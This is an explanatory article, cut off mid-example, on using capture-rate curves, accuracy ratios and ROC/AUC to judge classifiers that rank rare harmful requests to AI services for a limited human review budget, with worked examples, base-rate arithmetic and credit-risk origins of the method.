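# Capture-rate curves and accuracy ratios for ranking rare harmful requests under a fixed human review budget

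## What must a classifier do when people can review only a few requests?

A capture-rate curve, or cumulative accuracy profile (CAP), shows how well a system ranks cases from most to least suspicious. It plots the share of bad cases found against the share of the list reviewed, starting from the top. The accuracy ratio summarizes the curve in one number. Banks use both to check whether a credit score identifies the borrowers who later default. Companies that run large AI models have a similar ranking problem because they receive far more requests than people could read, and a few of those requests seek help with something like an attack or a weapon. A classifier is a program that rates how much a request looks like a breach of the rules, and its ratings determine which requests staff see.

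OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems, including classifiers, search ChatGPT users' content and behaviour at scale. Trained staff then assess flagged items in the context of the surrounding conversation. They can ban the user, dismiss the case or pass it up for closer review. Only a limited subset of cases reaches in-depth investigation, which may end in a referral to the police. Human review has the least capacity in this process, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reported that a very small team at OpenAI fell behind with millions of ChatGPT messages to go through.

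In the simplest version of the task, the classifier gives every request a score, which is higher the more the request resembles harmful ones, meaning prompts or outputs that break the policy in force. Reviewers start at the highest score and work down. If they have time for k requests in a day, they read the top k, and nobody reads the rest.

For example, a provider might handle N = 1,000,000 requests a day, of which P = 100 are harmful, and have enough staff to review k = 500. The base rate, π = P/N, is the harmful share of all requests, here 0.01%. The review budget is 0.05% of traffic. If reviewers picked their 500 requests at random, they would find a harmful one about once every twenty days on average. With a perfect ranking, they would find all 100 every day and still spend 400 reviews on harmless requests. A real classifier falls somewhere between these, and must rank as many of the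 100 harmful requests as it can in the top 500.

### Four counts and what to make of them

Suppose that the classifier gets 60 of the 100 harmful requests into the top 500. Every request then falls into one of four cells.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Not reviewed | 40 | 999,460 | 999,500 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The capture rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of all harmful requests that reviewers see, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, here 440 out of 999,900, or 0.044%. Precision is the share of reviewed requests that are harmful, here 60 out of 500, or 12%. The first two rates each use numbers from only one column of the table, but precision uses a row that combines both columns, so it depends heavily on how many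 requests are harmful.

A threshold is the score at which the classifier starts to flag requests. Under a fixed budget of 500 reviews a day, the threshold is the day's 500th-highest score, and it rises when more suspicious traffic comes in. If a provider fixes the threshold instead, the review queue grows and shrinks. A provider that reviews requests as they arrive cannot know the day's top 500 until the day is over, so it has to set a threshold from recent traffic and adjust it when the queue gets too long.

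Plain accuracy, the share of all requests that end up in the right cell, is useless here because it favors a classifier that never finds a harmful request. A classifier that flags nothing gets only the 100 harmful requests wrong, so it is 99.99% accurate, while the classifier in the table is 99.952% accurate. Even a perfect ranking is only 99.96% accurate when the budget is fully used, because 400 harmless requests land in the reviewed row.

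### Precision when harm is rare

A tester can measure the capture rate on harmful requests alone and the false positive rate on harmless requests alone, in whatever proportion the test set happens to contain them. To get from there to precision on live traffic takes Bayes' rule, which here reads:

precision = (π × capture rate) / (π × capture rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged, and the denominator is that share plus the share that is harmless but flagged.

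A classifier that captures 90% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests in the example's traffic. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. Its precision is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9%, so reviewers see about 111 false alarms for each harmful request they find.

Reviewers would need twenty days to read one day's flags. If they picked 500 of the 10,089 at random, they would find four or five harmful requests, less than 5% of all harmful requests, even though the classifier flags 90%. Reading the flags in score order should do better, but how much better depends on the order within the flagged group, which the 90% capture rate and 1% false positive rate don't measure. To fit all 90 flagged harmful requests into 500 reviews, the classifier could raise at most 410 false alarms. That would be a false positive rate of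 0.041%, about 24 times lower than 1%.

Test sets tend to hide this. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), therefore adds precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% to the results from its balanced sets. The same calculation for the classifier with 90% capture and a 1% false positive rate gives these figures, with two lower base rates added:

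| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per find |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 82.6% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.01% (running example) | 0.9% | 111 |

The classifier is the same in every row. The lowest of the three percentages that *SITO* assumes, 1%, is still a hundred times the percentage in the running example.

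The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considers a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions leave traces in ten records each, and one security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false positive rate, lowering the capture rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%. Keeping the capture rate at 100% but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces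 the share to about 2%. The capture rate cannot exceed 100%, so raising it can improve precision only so much, while false positive rates can differ between systems by factors of a thousand.

Axelsson also expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms if too many were false, even when there were few enough to investigate. Studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though Axelsson noted that nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. In the running example, precision cannot exceed 20% when reviewers use their whole budget, because they read 500 requests and only 100 are harmful. People whose whole job is to read flagged requests may tolerate that better than an officer who has to stop other work to check alarms.

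Fewer false alarms let reviewers find the same number of harmful requests with less work. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reported on a classifier that scores images for child sexual abuse to guide human reviewers. In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. Precision therefore rose by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which is consistent with the reported doubling in the likelihood that a flagged image was abusive. A rise from 1% to 2% would fit these figures, as would one from 40% to 80%, but reviewers would have to check far more images for each abusive one in the first case.

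### How rare harm is on real services

The running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000 is of the same order as the clearest public estimates from an AI provider, although those estimates concern people in distress rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly active users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put the share of messages at 0.05%, using a broader definition that included implicit signs and suicidal ideation. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, it estimated 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, and the message rate equals the example's base rate. A million messages would therefore contain about 500 of the first kind and 100 of the second.

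The rate depends on whether users or messages are counted. If a user sends fifty messages in a week and one shows signs of psychosis, the user counts toward the rate among users, but only one of the fifty messages counts toward the rate among messages. In the suicide figures, the definition also changes between users and messages, so the change of unit doesn't fully explain the threefold gap. A provider that compares its review budget with a base rate therefore has to count both in the same unit, whether its reviewers read single messages or whole conversations. Anthropic counted by conversation when it examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality, which is also not misuse, in roughly 1 in 1,300.

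OpenAI called its figures initial estimates and warned that, because the events are so rare, even small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. Like Axelsson, it reasoned that a system that finds a useful share of the rare cases will also pick up false positives, and it used the same example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

Providers publish less about misuse itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. This flag rate is not a base rate, because it includes false alarms and omits harmful requests the system missed. An earlier version of the system refused 0.38% of production traffic,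 but the difference doesn't show that weapons requests fell by seven eighths. If the system catches at least half of the harmful requests in its field, however, the flag rate implies that they make up no more than 0.1% of traffic.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a lapse in which Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from that period for harmful biological content. Out of about 133 million exchanges, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to test it. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts,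 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The 62 unexplained transcripts amount to fewer than one for every two million exchanges. But contractors are not the general public, and staff did not read the many transcripts that the model passed over, so the true number of misuse cases could be above zero.

Most other published numbers are counts without a denominator. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives reports of child abuse material, but it does not give the total number of accounts or requests. The bans also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so violations overall may be fairly common while the most serious kinds are rare. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed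 out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its referrals either. A provider has to estimate its own π from human-labelled requests, and at these rates nearly all the requests in a random sample will be harmless.

### Blocking without a reviewer

The weapons classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe are meant to refuse requests immediately, without human review, so no review budget limits how much they can flag. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a milder approach. When a classifier flags a biology request to the model Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. False positives then burden users, who get a weaker answer, rather than reviewers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it considered the potential harm from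 misuse catastrophic. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. A provider that blocks automatically might accept 9,999 false alarms a day in order to catch 90 harmful requests, but staff with only 500 reviews could not get through that many flags.

Blocking and review also use the score differently. A blocking system compares each request's score with a threshold and treats all requests above it the same way. A review queue uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or making any other change that preserves their order, would leave the same 500 requests at the top. Most changes in order make no difference to reviewers either, because they happen far below the top 500. An improved classifier that moves a harmful request from rank 700,000 to rank 1,000 doesn't help reviewers find it, but one that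 moves it from rank 600 to rank 400 does.

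## How is a capture-rate curve drawn, and what does the accuracy ratio measure?

The classifier's 60% capture rate in the running example applies to only one review budget. The rate would be different with enough staff for 200 reviews or for 2,000, and a provider still deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know the rate for each option. The capture-rate curve shows the capture rate at every budget. A million requests are too many to work through by hand, so a list of ten requests, two of them harmful, will show how to draw the curve.

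### Ten requests

To draw the curve, we first sort the requests from the highest score to the lowest. We then go down the list, using the correct labels to count the harmful requests, and after each request we record how much of the list we have covered and how many of the harmful requests we have found. The table also includes the false positive rate for later use, though it isn't part of the curve.

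| Rank | Score | Label | Share of list reviewed | Capture rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | harmless | 10% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.91 | harmful | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.88 | harmless | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.74 | harmless | 40% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0.69 | harmful | 50% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 0.40 | harmless | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.33 | harmless | 70% | 100% | 62.5% |
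| 8 | 0.21 | harmless | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.12 | harmless | 90% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 0.05 | harmless | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curve plots the capture rate against the share of the list reviewed, with straight lines joining the points. It starts at zero, before any review, and is still at zero after the first request. It rises to 50% at the second request, stays there through the fourth, then rises to 100% at the fifth and stays there. A reviewer with time for three requests would find one of the two harmful ones, and a reviewer with time for five would find both.

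Two other lines make the curve easier to judge. A random order puts, on average, 10% of the harmful requests in the first 10% of the list, 20% in the first 20%, and so on, which gives a diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. A perfect ranking puts both harmful requests at the top, so its curve reaches 50% after one request and 100% after two, and stays there.

The base rate π determines the slope of the perfect curve. Each review moves the curve right by 1/N and, if the request is harmful, up by 1/P. As long as every reviewed request is harmful, the slope is therefore (1/P)/(1/N) = N/P, which is 1/π. No ranking can produce a steeper curve, because each review finds at most one harmful request. The perfect curve keeps this slope until the reviewed share equals π, where it reaches 100% and flattens. In the list of ten, π is 20%, so the curve has a slope of 5 and flattens at 20%.

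In the running example, the perfect curve has a slope of 10,000 up to its corner at 0.01% of traffic, or 100 requests. On a plot ten centimetres wide, this rising part would take up a hundredth of a millimetre. The review budget is 500 requests, which is on the flat part of the curve. If the provider could review only 50 requests, even a perfect ranking would find only half of the harmful ones.

### Origins in credit risk

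The curve comes from methods for checking credit ratings. In *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*, Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003) called it the most popular validation technique then in use, and referred readers to a 2000 report by Sobehart, Keenan and Stein for the rating company Moody's for a detailed explanation. Interest in such methods was growing because Basel II, the new international banking rules, would let banks use their own ratings to work out how much capital they must hold, so supervisors needed ways to check the quality of those ratings.

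Falkenstein and Boral, who also worked at Moody's, gave an early, plain account of the plot in *Some Empirical Results on the Merton Model* (2001), calling it a power curve. In their example, 10% of companies default. A perfect model puts all the defaulters in the worst-scored 10% of the sample, whereas a realistic one might put 30% of them there and 40% in the worst-scored 20%. They then compared ways of predicting default on Moody's data for 14,500 US companies and 1,450 defaulters. The Merton model, which treats a company's shares as an option on its assets, had an accuracy ratio of 0.748. A much cruder measure, net income divided by assets, had a ratio of 0.732. Adding a company's percentiles on the two measures gave 0.799, a larger gain than any refinement of the Merton model had produced. The base rate of default in this data was roughly 10%, about a thousand times that of the running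 example.

Other fields use the same plot under other names. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) lists the names Gini curve, power curve and Lorenz curve. Marketers, who rank customers by how likely they are to buy, usually call it a gains curve. Actuaries call it the concentration curve, as *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022) points out, though they draw it mirrored.

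Calling a capture-rate curve a "Lorenz curve" is slightly loose. Economists draw a Lorenz curve by ordering people from poorest to richest and adding up their wealth, so the same quantity determines both the order and the total. A capture-rate curve orders cases by a model's scores and adds up actual outcomes. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) distinguishes the two for insurance, where the total is the cost of claims. It draws one curve with policies ordered by actual cost, starting with the most expensive, and a second with policies ordered by the premium that a model assigns. The second curve can never rise above the first. When the outcome is only harmful or harmless, ordering requests by outcome puts all the harmful ones first, so the mirrored Lorenz curve, which starts from the largest values, is the curve of the perfect ranking.

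### The accuracy ratio

The accuracy ratio (AR) is the area between the classifier's curve and the random line, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random line. A random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. A classifier that tends to rank harmless requests above harmful ones gets a negative score.

For the list of ten, the strips under the curve add up to an area of 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the 0.5 under the random line. The perfect curve misses only a triangle in the top left corner, with a width of 0.2 and a height of 1, so the area under it is 0.9, or 0.4 more than under the random line. The accuracy ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which means that the classifier's curve encloses half as much area above the random line as the perfect curve does. It does not mean that reviewers find half of the harmful requests.

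The accuracy ratio can also be calculated from the ROC curve, which plots the capture rate against the false positive rate instead of the share of all requests reviewed. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The ten requests form 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request at rank 2 scores higher than seven of the harmless ones, and the one at rank 5 scores higher than five, so the AUC is 12/16 = 0.75. The accuracy ratio is 2 × AUC − 1 = 0.5.

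Engelmann and colleagues proved that this always works. The proof starts from how the two horizontal axes relate. The reviewed share of all requests, x, is the denominator of the formula for precision:

x = π × capture rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

After five of the ten requests, for instance, x = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5.

The area under the capture-rate curve is a sum of thin vertical strips, each as tall as the capture rate at that point and as wide as a small step in x. The formula splits every step into two parts. One part is (1 − π) times a step in the false positive rate, and strips of that width add up to (1 − π) times the area under the ROC curve. The other part is π times a step in the capture rate itself. Strips whose height and width both come from the capture rate fill the triangle under a diagonal, which has an area of one half, so this part adds π/2. Together:

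area under the CAP = (1 − π) × AUC + π/2

*Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) explains this without using strips. The area under the capture-rate curve is the chance that a random bad case ranks above a random case from the whole population, with ties counting half. The second case is good with probability 1 − π, and then the chance that the first ranks above it is the AUC. The second case is also bad with probability π, and then the chance is one half by symmetry.

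For the perfect curve the missing triangle has a width of π and a height of 1, so the area under it is 1 − π/2. Subtracting the random line's 1/2 leaves (1 − π)/2. The accuracy ratio is then

AR = [(1 − π) × AUC + π/2 − 1/2] / [(1 − π)/2] = [(1 − π) × (AUC − 1/2)] / [(1 − π)/2] = 2 × AUC − 1

The factor 1 − π appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the list of ten, the area under the curve should be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.7, which matches the total from the strips.

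Dividing by 1 − π is easy to forget when working from the capture-rate curve, because the ROC curve only requires doubling the area and subtracting 1. In an example from *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026), the area under the capture-rate curve is 0.6815. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.363, and dividing that by 1 − π gives the correct value, 0.4395. The AUC of 0.7197 gives the same value, up to rounding. Counting pairs also gives 0.4395, and statisticians call the number Somers' D when it is calculated this way. Machine-learning texts tend to call it the Gini index.

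For a randomly chosen pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the accuracy ratio (AR) is the chance that the harmful one has the higher score minus the chance that the harmless one does. In the list of ten, the pair counts give 12/16 − 4/16 = 0.5. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) gives this interpretation for borrowers.

AR is the AUC on a different scale, so the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order. Both also weight every pair of one harmful and one harmless request equally, wherever the pair sits in the list, so two classifiers with the same AR may capture very different numbers of harmful requests in the first 500.

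### Tied scores

Richard (2018), in *ROC versus CAP*, warned that AR = 2AUC − 1 holds only when no two cases have the same score, but the proof by Engelmann and colleagues covers rating systems with a limited number of grades, where ties are common. They differ because they draw the curve differently. Engelmann and colleagues plot one point per distinct score, after the last case with that score, and join the points with straight lines. Richard plots one point per case, which forces some order on tied cases.

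Suppose the requests at ranks 4 and 5, one harmless and one harmful, had the same score. Plotting them one by one gives an AR of 0.5 if the harmless request comes first and 0.625 if the harmful one does. Drawing a single straight line across both gives 0.5625, halfway between. The AUC, counting the tied pair as half a win, is 12.5/16, and 2 × 12.5/16 − 1 is also 0.5625.

Ties matter when a system produces only a few different scores, as a language model does when asked to grade each request from 1 to 10. If 3,000 of the day's million requests get the top grade, the curve's first point after the origin is at 0.3% of traffic, six times the review budget of 500 requests. The straight line from the origin to that point shows the share of harmful requests reviewers can expect to catch if they pick 500 of the 3,000 at random. A curve with one point per request might show a higher or lower share,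 depending on how the software sorted the ties.

### What changes with the base rate

If the score distributions for harmful and harmless requests each stay the same, the AUC and the AR do not depend on π, but the capture-rate curve does. In the table, the classifier has an AUC of 0.95 throughout, and only the mix of requests changes.

| Base rate | Area under the CAP | Area under the perfect curve | Accuracy ratio |
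|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7250 | 0.7500 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.9050 | 0.9500 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.9455 | 0.9950 | 0.90 |
| 0.01% | 0.9500 | 0.99995 | 0.90 |

The top and bottom curves differ because the highest possible capture rate rose, but someone comparing them side by side would think that the classifier had improved a great deal. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published a warning about this in a 2005 working paper, whose studies reflect their authors' views rather than official guidance. The curve's shape depends on the proportion of defaulters in the sample, so comparing curves by eye across different portfolios may mislead. According to the working paper, the area under the ROC curve can safely be compared between portfolios with different shares of defaulters, and by the same proof, so can the accuracy ratio.

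Falkenstein and Boral took the stricter view that accuracy ratios can only compare models on identical datasets. Their rule is better for misuse classifiers, because dividing by the perfect ranking's area removes the effect of how many harmful requests there are, but not the effect of what the requests are like. Whatever the base rate, a weapons classifier will get a higher AR on a test set whose harmless requests are cooking questions than on one where they are chemistry homework. The Basel working paper itself notes that credit ratings tend to score between 50% and 80%, and that these figures seem to depend strongly on the composition of the portfolio. But when two classifiers run on the same requests, their ARs have the same denominator. *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* observes that this denominator doesn't affect the choice between them, so comparing the raw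 areas gives the same result.

Because the curve depends on π, a provider needs to redraw it for live traffic before using it to assess a review budget. If the provider tests its classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the resulting curve is almost uninformative at 0.05%, because even a perfect ranking of that test set captures only 0.1% of the harmful requests in the first 0.05% of the list. To redraw the curve, the provider takes each threshold's capture rate and false positive rate from the test set, recalculates x using the base rate of live traffic, and plots the capture rate against the new x. The classifier from the first section that captures 90% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1% reaches that capture rate after 45.5% of a balanced list, but after only 1.009% of the example's traffic.

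The test set also needs enough harmless requests. With 1,000 of them, the lowest nonzero false positive rate it can measure is 0.1%. On live traffic, that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, twice the review budget. Everything reviewers would read therefore falls to the left of the test set's first false alarm on the curve.

### When the two curves nearly coincide

At a given threshold the capture-rate curve and the ROC curve have the same height, and only their horizontal positions differ. Richard describes the difference as a tilt: where the ROC curve goes straight up, the capture-rate curve goes up along a slope. Subtracting the false positive rate from x gives the size of the shift:

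x − false positive rate = π × (capture rate − false positive rate)

Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in brackets is between −1 and 1, and the horizontal gap between the two curves is at most π. In the list of ten, the gap is visible. After the fifth request, the capture-rate curve is at 50% on the horizontal axis and the ROC curve is at 37.5%. In the running example, the gap is at most 0.01% of the plot's width, so the two curves would look like one.

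*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a related result for models that predict where on a map something occurs. If a model gives each cell of the map a probability and all the probabilities are small, the ROC curve that the model predicts is approximately a reversed Lorenz curve of those probabilities. This is because nearly every cell is then empty, so a given share of the empty cells is almost the same as that share of all cells.

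At the scale of the budget, however, the gap matters. The example's classifier captures 60% of harmful requests after 0.05% of traffic has been reviewed, at a false positive rate of 0.044%. The difference of 0.006 percentage points is invisible on the full plot, but it is 12% of the distance from the left edge to the budget. This matches the classifier's 12% precision because the gap consists almost entirely of the harmful requests among those reviewed. Vertical differences can be larger still, because both curves are so steep at this end. After 50 reviews, a perfect ranking has captured half of the harmful requests, while its ROC curve reaches 100% at a false positive rate of zero. A provider that wants to know what 500 reviews will find should therefore read the capture-rate curve, which has the number of reviews on its axis. At 0.05%, the ROC curve instead shows how much the classifier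 captures by the time it has raised 500 false alarms.

### Slopes and dents

Tasche shows that the slope of the curve at any score equals the probability that a case with that score is bad, divided by the base rate. Multiplying the slope by the base rate π therefore gives the number of harmful requests one more review would find. If the curve in the running example has a slope of 200 at the budget, one in fifty of the requests around rank 500 is harmful, since 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. Another 100 reviews a day would then find about two more harmful requests, which the provider can weigh against the cost of the staff.

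If a higher score always means a higher probability of harm, the curve's slope falls as reviewers work down the list, which makes the curve concave. If the curve has a dent, where it flattens and then steepens again, some requests are more likely to be harmful than others that the classifier scored higher. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's working paper treats such a dent as a sign that the information behind the score is poorly used.

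Concavity also determines whether reading the highest-scored requests first is the best way to use the scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that the best order is by likelihood ratio, meaning how much more common a score is among bad cases than among good ones. When the curve is concave, this order matches the order of the scores, so no other way of choosing 500 requests from their scores alone would find more harmful ones on average. Another way might find more if the curve has a dent. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) quotes critics who considered it irrational and, in medicine, "unethical" to use a score with a dented curve directly.

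Engelmann and colleagues found dents in curves drawn from real data. They used a German central bank database with about 300,000 balance sheets and 3,000 insolvencies, and tested single accounting figures as if each were a credit score. They sorted companies into 20 groups by each figure, then re-sorted the groups by likelihood ratio. Re-sorting raised the AUC only from 78.76% to 78.84% for ordinary business income relative to total assets, but from 58.57% to 61.27% for the change in the ratio of net sales to total assets, and from 49.55% to 53.54% for current assets relative to total assets. Sorting groups by their observed likelihood ratios can never lower the AUC on the same data, so part of the smaller gains may be luck.

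The last of those figures had an accuracy ratio just below zero before the new sorting. A ratio near zero can mean that a score carries no information, but it can also come from a score that puts bad cases at both ends. Engelmann and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch in which some defaulters score lower than almost all the sound companies and others score higher. The accuracy ratio measures whether the order is right, so it can miss useful information in a score whose order is wrong. Something similar could happen with a misuse classifier that gives its highest scores to lurid wording, if most of that wording comes from people writing fiction and people with real plans phrase their requests more carefully.

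The effect of a dent in the curve depends on where it falls relative to the review budget. Suppose reviewers can read 500 requests, and the top 100 contain 5 harmful ones while the next 400 contain 55. Reviewers who read all 500 find all 60, even though the classifier has the order wrong. If illness among the staff limits them to 100 requests, they would find only 5 in the top 100, but could expect to find about 14 by picking 100 at random from the next 400. A dent that straddles the budget reduces the number of harmful requests found every day. If ranks 401 to 500 contain two harmful requests and ranks 501 to 600 contain eight, swapping the two blocks would let reviewers find six more for the same work.

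Some dents are due to chance, which can produce flat stretches and jumps when there are few harmful examples. Curves from actual data typically have some dents, as *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* notes, and *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) remarks that everybody writes that ROC curves should be concave yet uses ones that are not. The curve for the list of ten starts with a dent because the top request is harmless, but one request is no evidence that requests with the highest scores are less dangerous than those scored just below them.

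A common repair is to replace the curve with its concave hull, the outline a string would make if stretched over it. This means merging neighbouring requests into groups until the harmful share falls from each group to the next. The list of ten becomes three groups: ranks 1 and 2, half of them harmful; ranks 3 to 5, a third of them harmful; and the remaining five, none of them harmful. The accuracy ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6875, although the classifier has not changed. The groups fit chance patterns in these ten requests, so the gain could vanish on the next ten. A provider that smooths its scores this way should work out the groups on one set of labelled requests and draw the curve on another.

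## Do ROC curves mislead when harmful requests are rare?

The AUC and the accuracy ratio give every pair of one harmful and one harmless request the same weight, but reviewers only see the top of the list. Many authors therefore warn against ROC curves when positive cases are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), for example, calls the AUC potentially "deceptive" under severe imbalance. The warning combines two complaints. First, a false positive rate high enough to overwhelm the reviewers looks tiny on the horizontal axis. Second, nearly all of the area under the curve comes from false positive rates too high for any review team to handle.

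### How little of the plot reviewers can use

In the running example, 500 false alarms would use up the whole day's budget, yet this is a false positive rate of only 0.05%. On a ROC plot ten centimetres wide, everything that reviewers could read lies in the leftmost twentieth of a millimetre. A point one millimetre from the left edge looks excellent, but its false positive rate is 1%, or 9,999 false alarms a day.

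The false positive rate looks small because its denominator is the number of harmless requests, which is huge. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) observed that when negative cases far outnumber positive ones, a large change in the number of false positives can barely change the false positive rate. They compared two algorithms on cancer detection data. On the ROC plot, both seemed nearly perfect and about equally good. The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the capture rate, showed that one was clearly better and that both were far from perfect. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUC for the same reason and instead measures how much a classifier can capture while keeping false positives below a set share of its detections.

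The part of the ROC plot to the left of a 0.05% false positive rate has a width of 0.0005 and a height of 1, so it contributes at most 0.0005 to the AUC. Suppose a classifier puts 500 harmless requests at the top of the list and all 100 harmful ones directly below them. Each harmful request outscores 999,400 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.9995 and the accuracy ratio is 0.999, but reviewers find no harmful requests. Another classifier puts 60 harmful requests at the very top and scatters the other 40 at random through the list. Its AUC is about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but reviewers find at least 60 harmful requests.

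In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued against ROC plots using simulations and real data. They simulated scores for 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At one point on its ROC curve, a simulated classifier captured half of the positive cases at a false positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negative cases, that meant 160 false positives and a precision of 76%. With 10,000, it meant 1,600 false positives and a precision of 24%, although the ROC curve was the same.

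Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated a second classifier that placed more of its positive cases near the top of the ranking. Both classifiers had an AUC of 0.8. Their score distributions give simple formulas for the capture rate, which can be applied to the running example. The capture rate is the fourth root of the false positive rate for the second classifier and 1 − (1 − false positive rate)⁴ for the first. With 500 reviews a day, the second classifier would find about 15 of the 100 harmful requests, while the first would find one every five days.

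The real data came from a search for microRNA genes, which code for short molecules that regulate other genes. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five tools on 111 known microRNA genes and 13,444 other candidates from a worm's genome. The tool RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder did better at the left edge of the ROC plot, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.106, about twice RNAmicro's 0.054. At one threshold, MiRFinder's capture rate and precision were both around 25%, or about 28 real genes in a list of 111. A biologist who could check only a short list and chose the tool by its AUC would have picked RNAmicro, even though MiRFinder was better at ranking real genes near the top.

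### Three classifiers with an AUC of 0.99

An AUC of 0.8 is mediocre, but the problem also affects better classifiers. In a standard model, the scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, illustrates this model with height. Men in his example average 178.4 cm and women 164.7 cm, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 7.1 cm. If height were a score for telling men from women, the AUC would be 0.906, the chance that a random man is taller than a random woman.

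Only the order of the scores matters, so we can rescale them to give harmless requests a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let harmful requests have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. At a threshold t, the two rates are

false positive rate = Φ(−t)

capture rate = Φ((μ − t)/σ)

The first equation gives t = −Φ⁻¹(false positive rate). Putting that into the second, and writing a for μ/σ and b for 1/σ, gives the ROC curve:

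capture rate = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(false positive rate))

For the AUC, take the score of a random harmful request and subtract that of a random harmless one. The difference is also normal, with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². It is positive with probability Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), and dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by σ gives

AUC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

An AUC of 0.99 requires a/√(1 + b²) = Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. Many pairs of a and b satisfy this, including a = 4.194 with b = 1.5, a = 3.290 with b = 1, and a = 2.713 with b = 0.6. All three classifiers have an accuracy ratio of 0.98.

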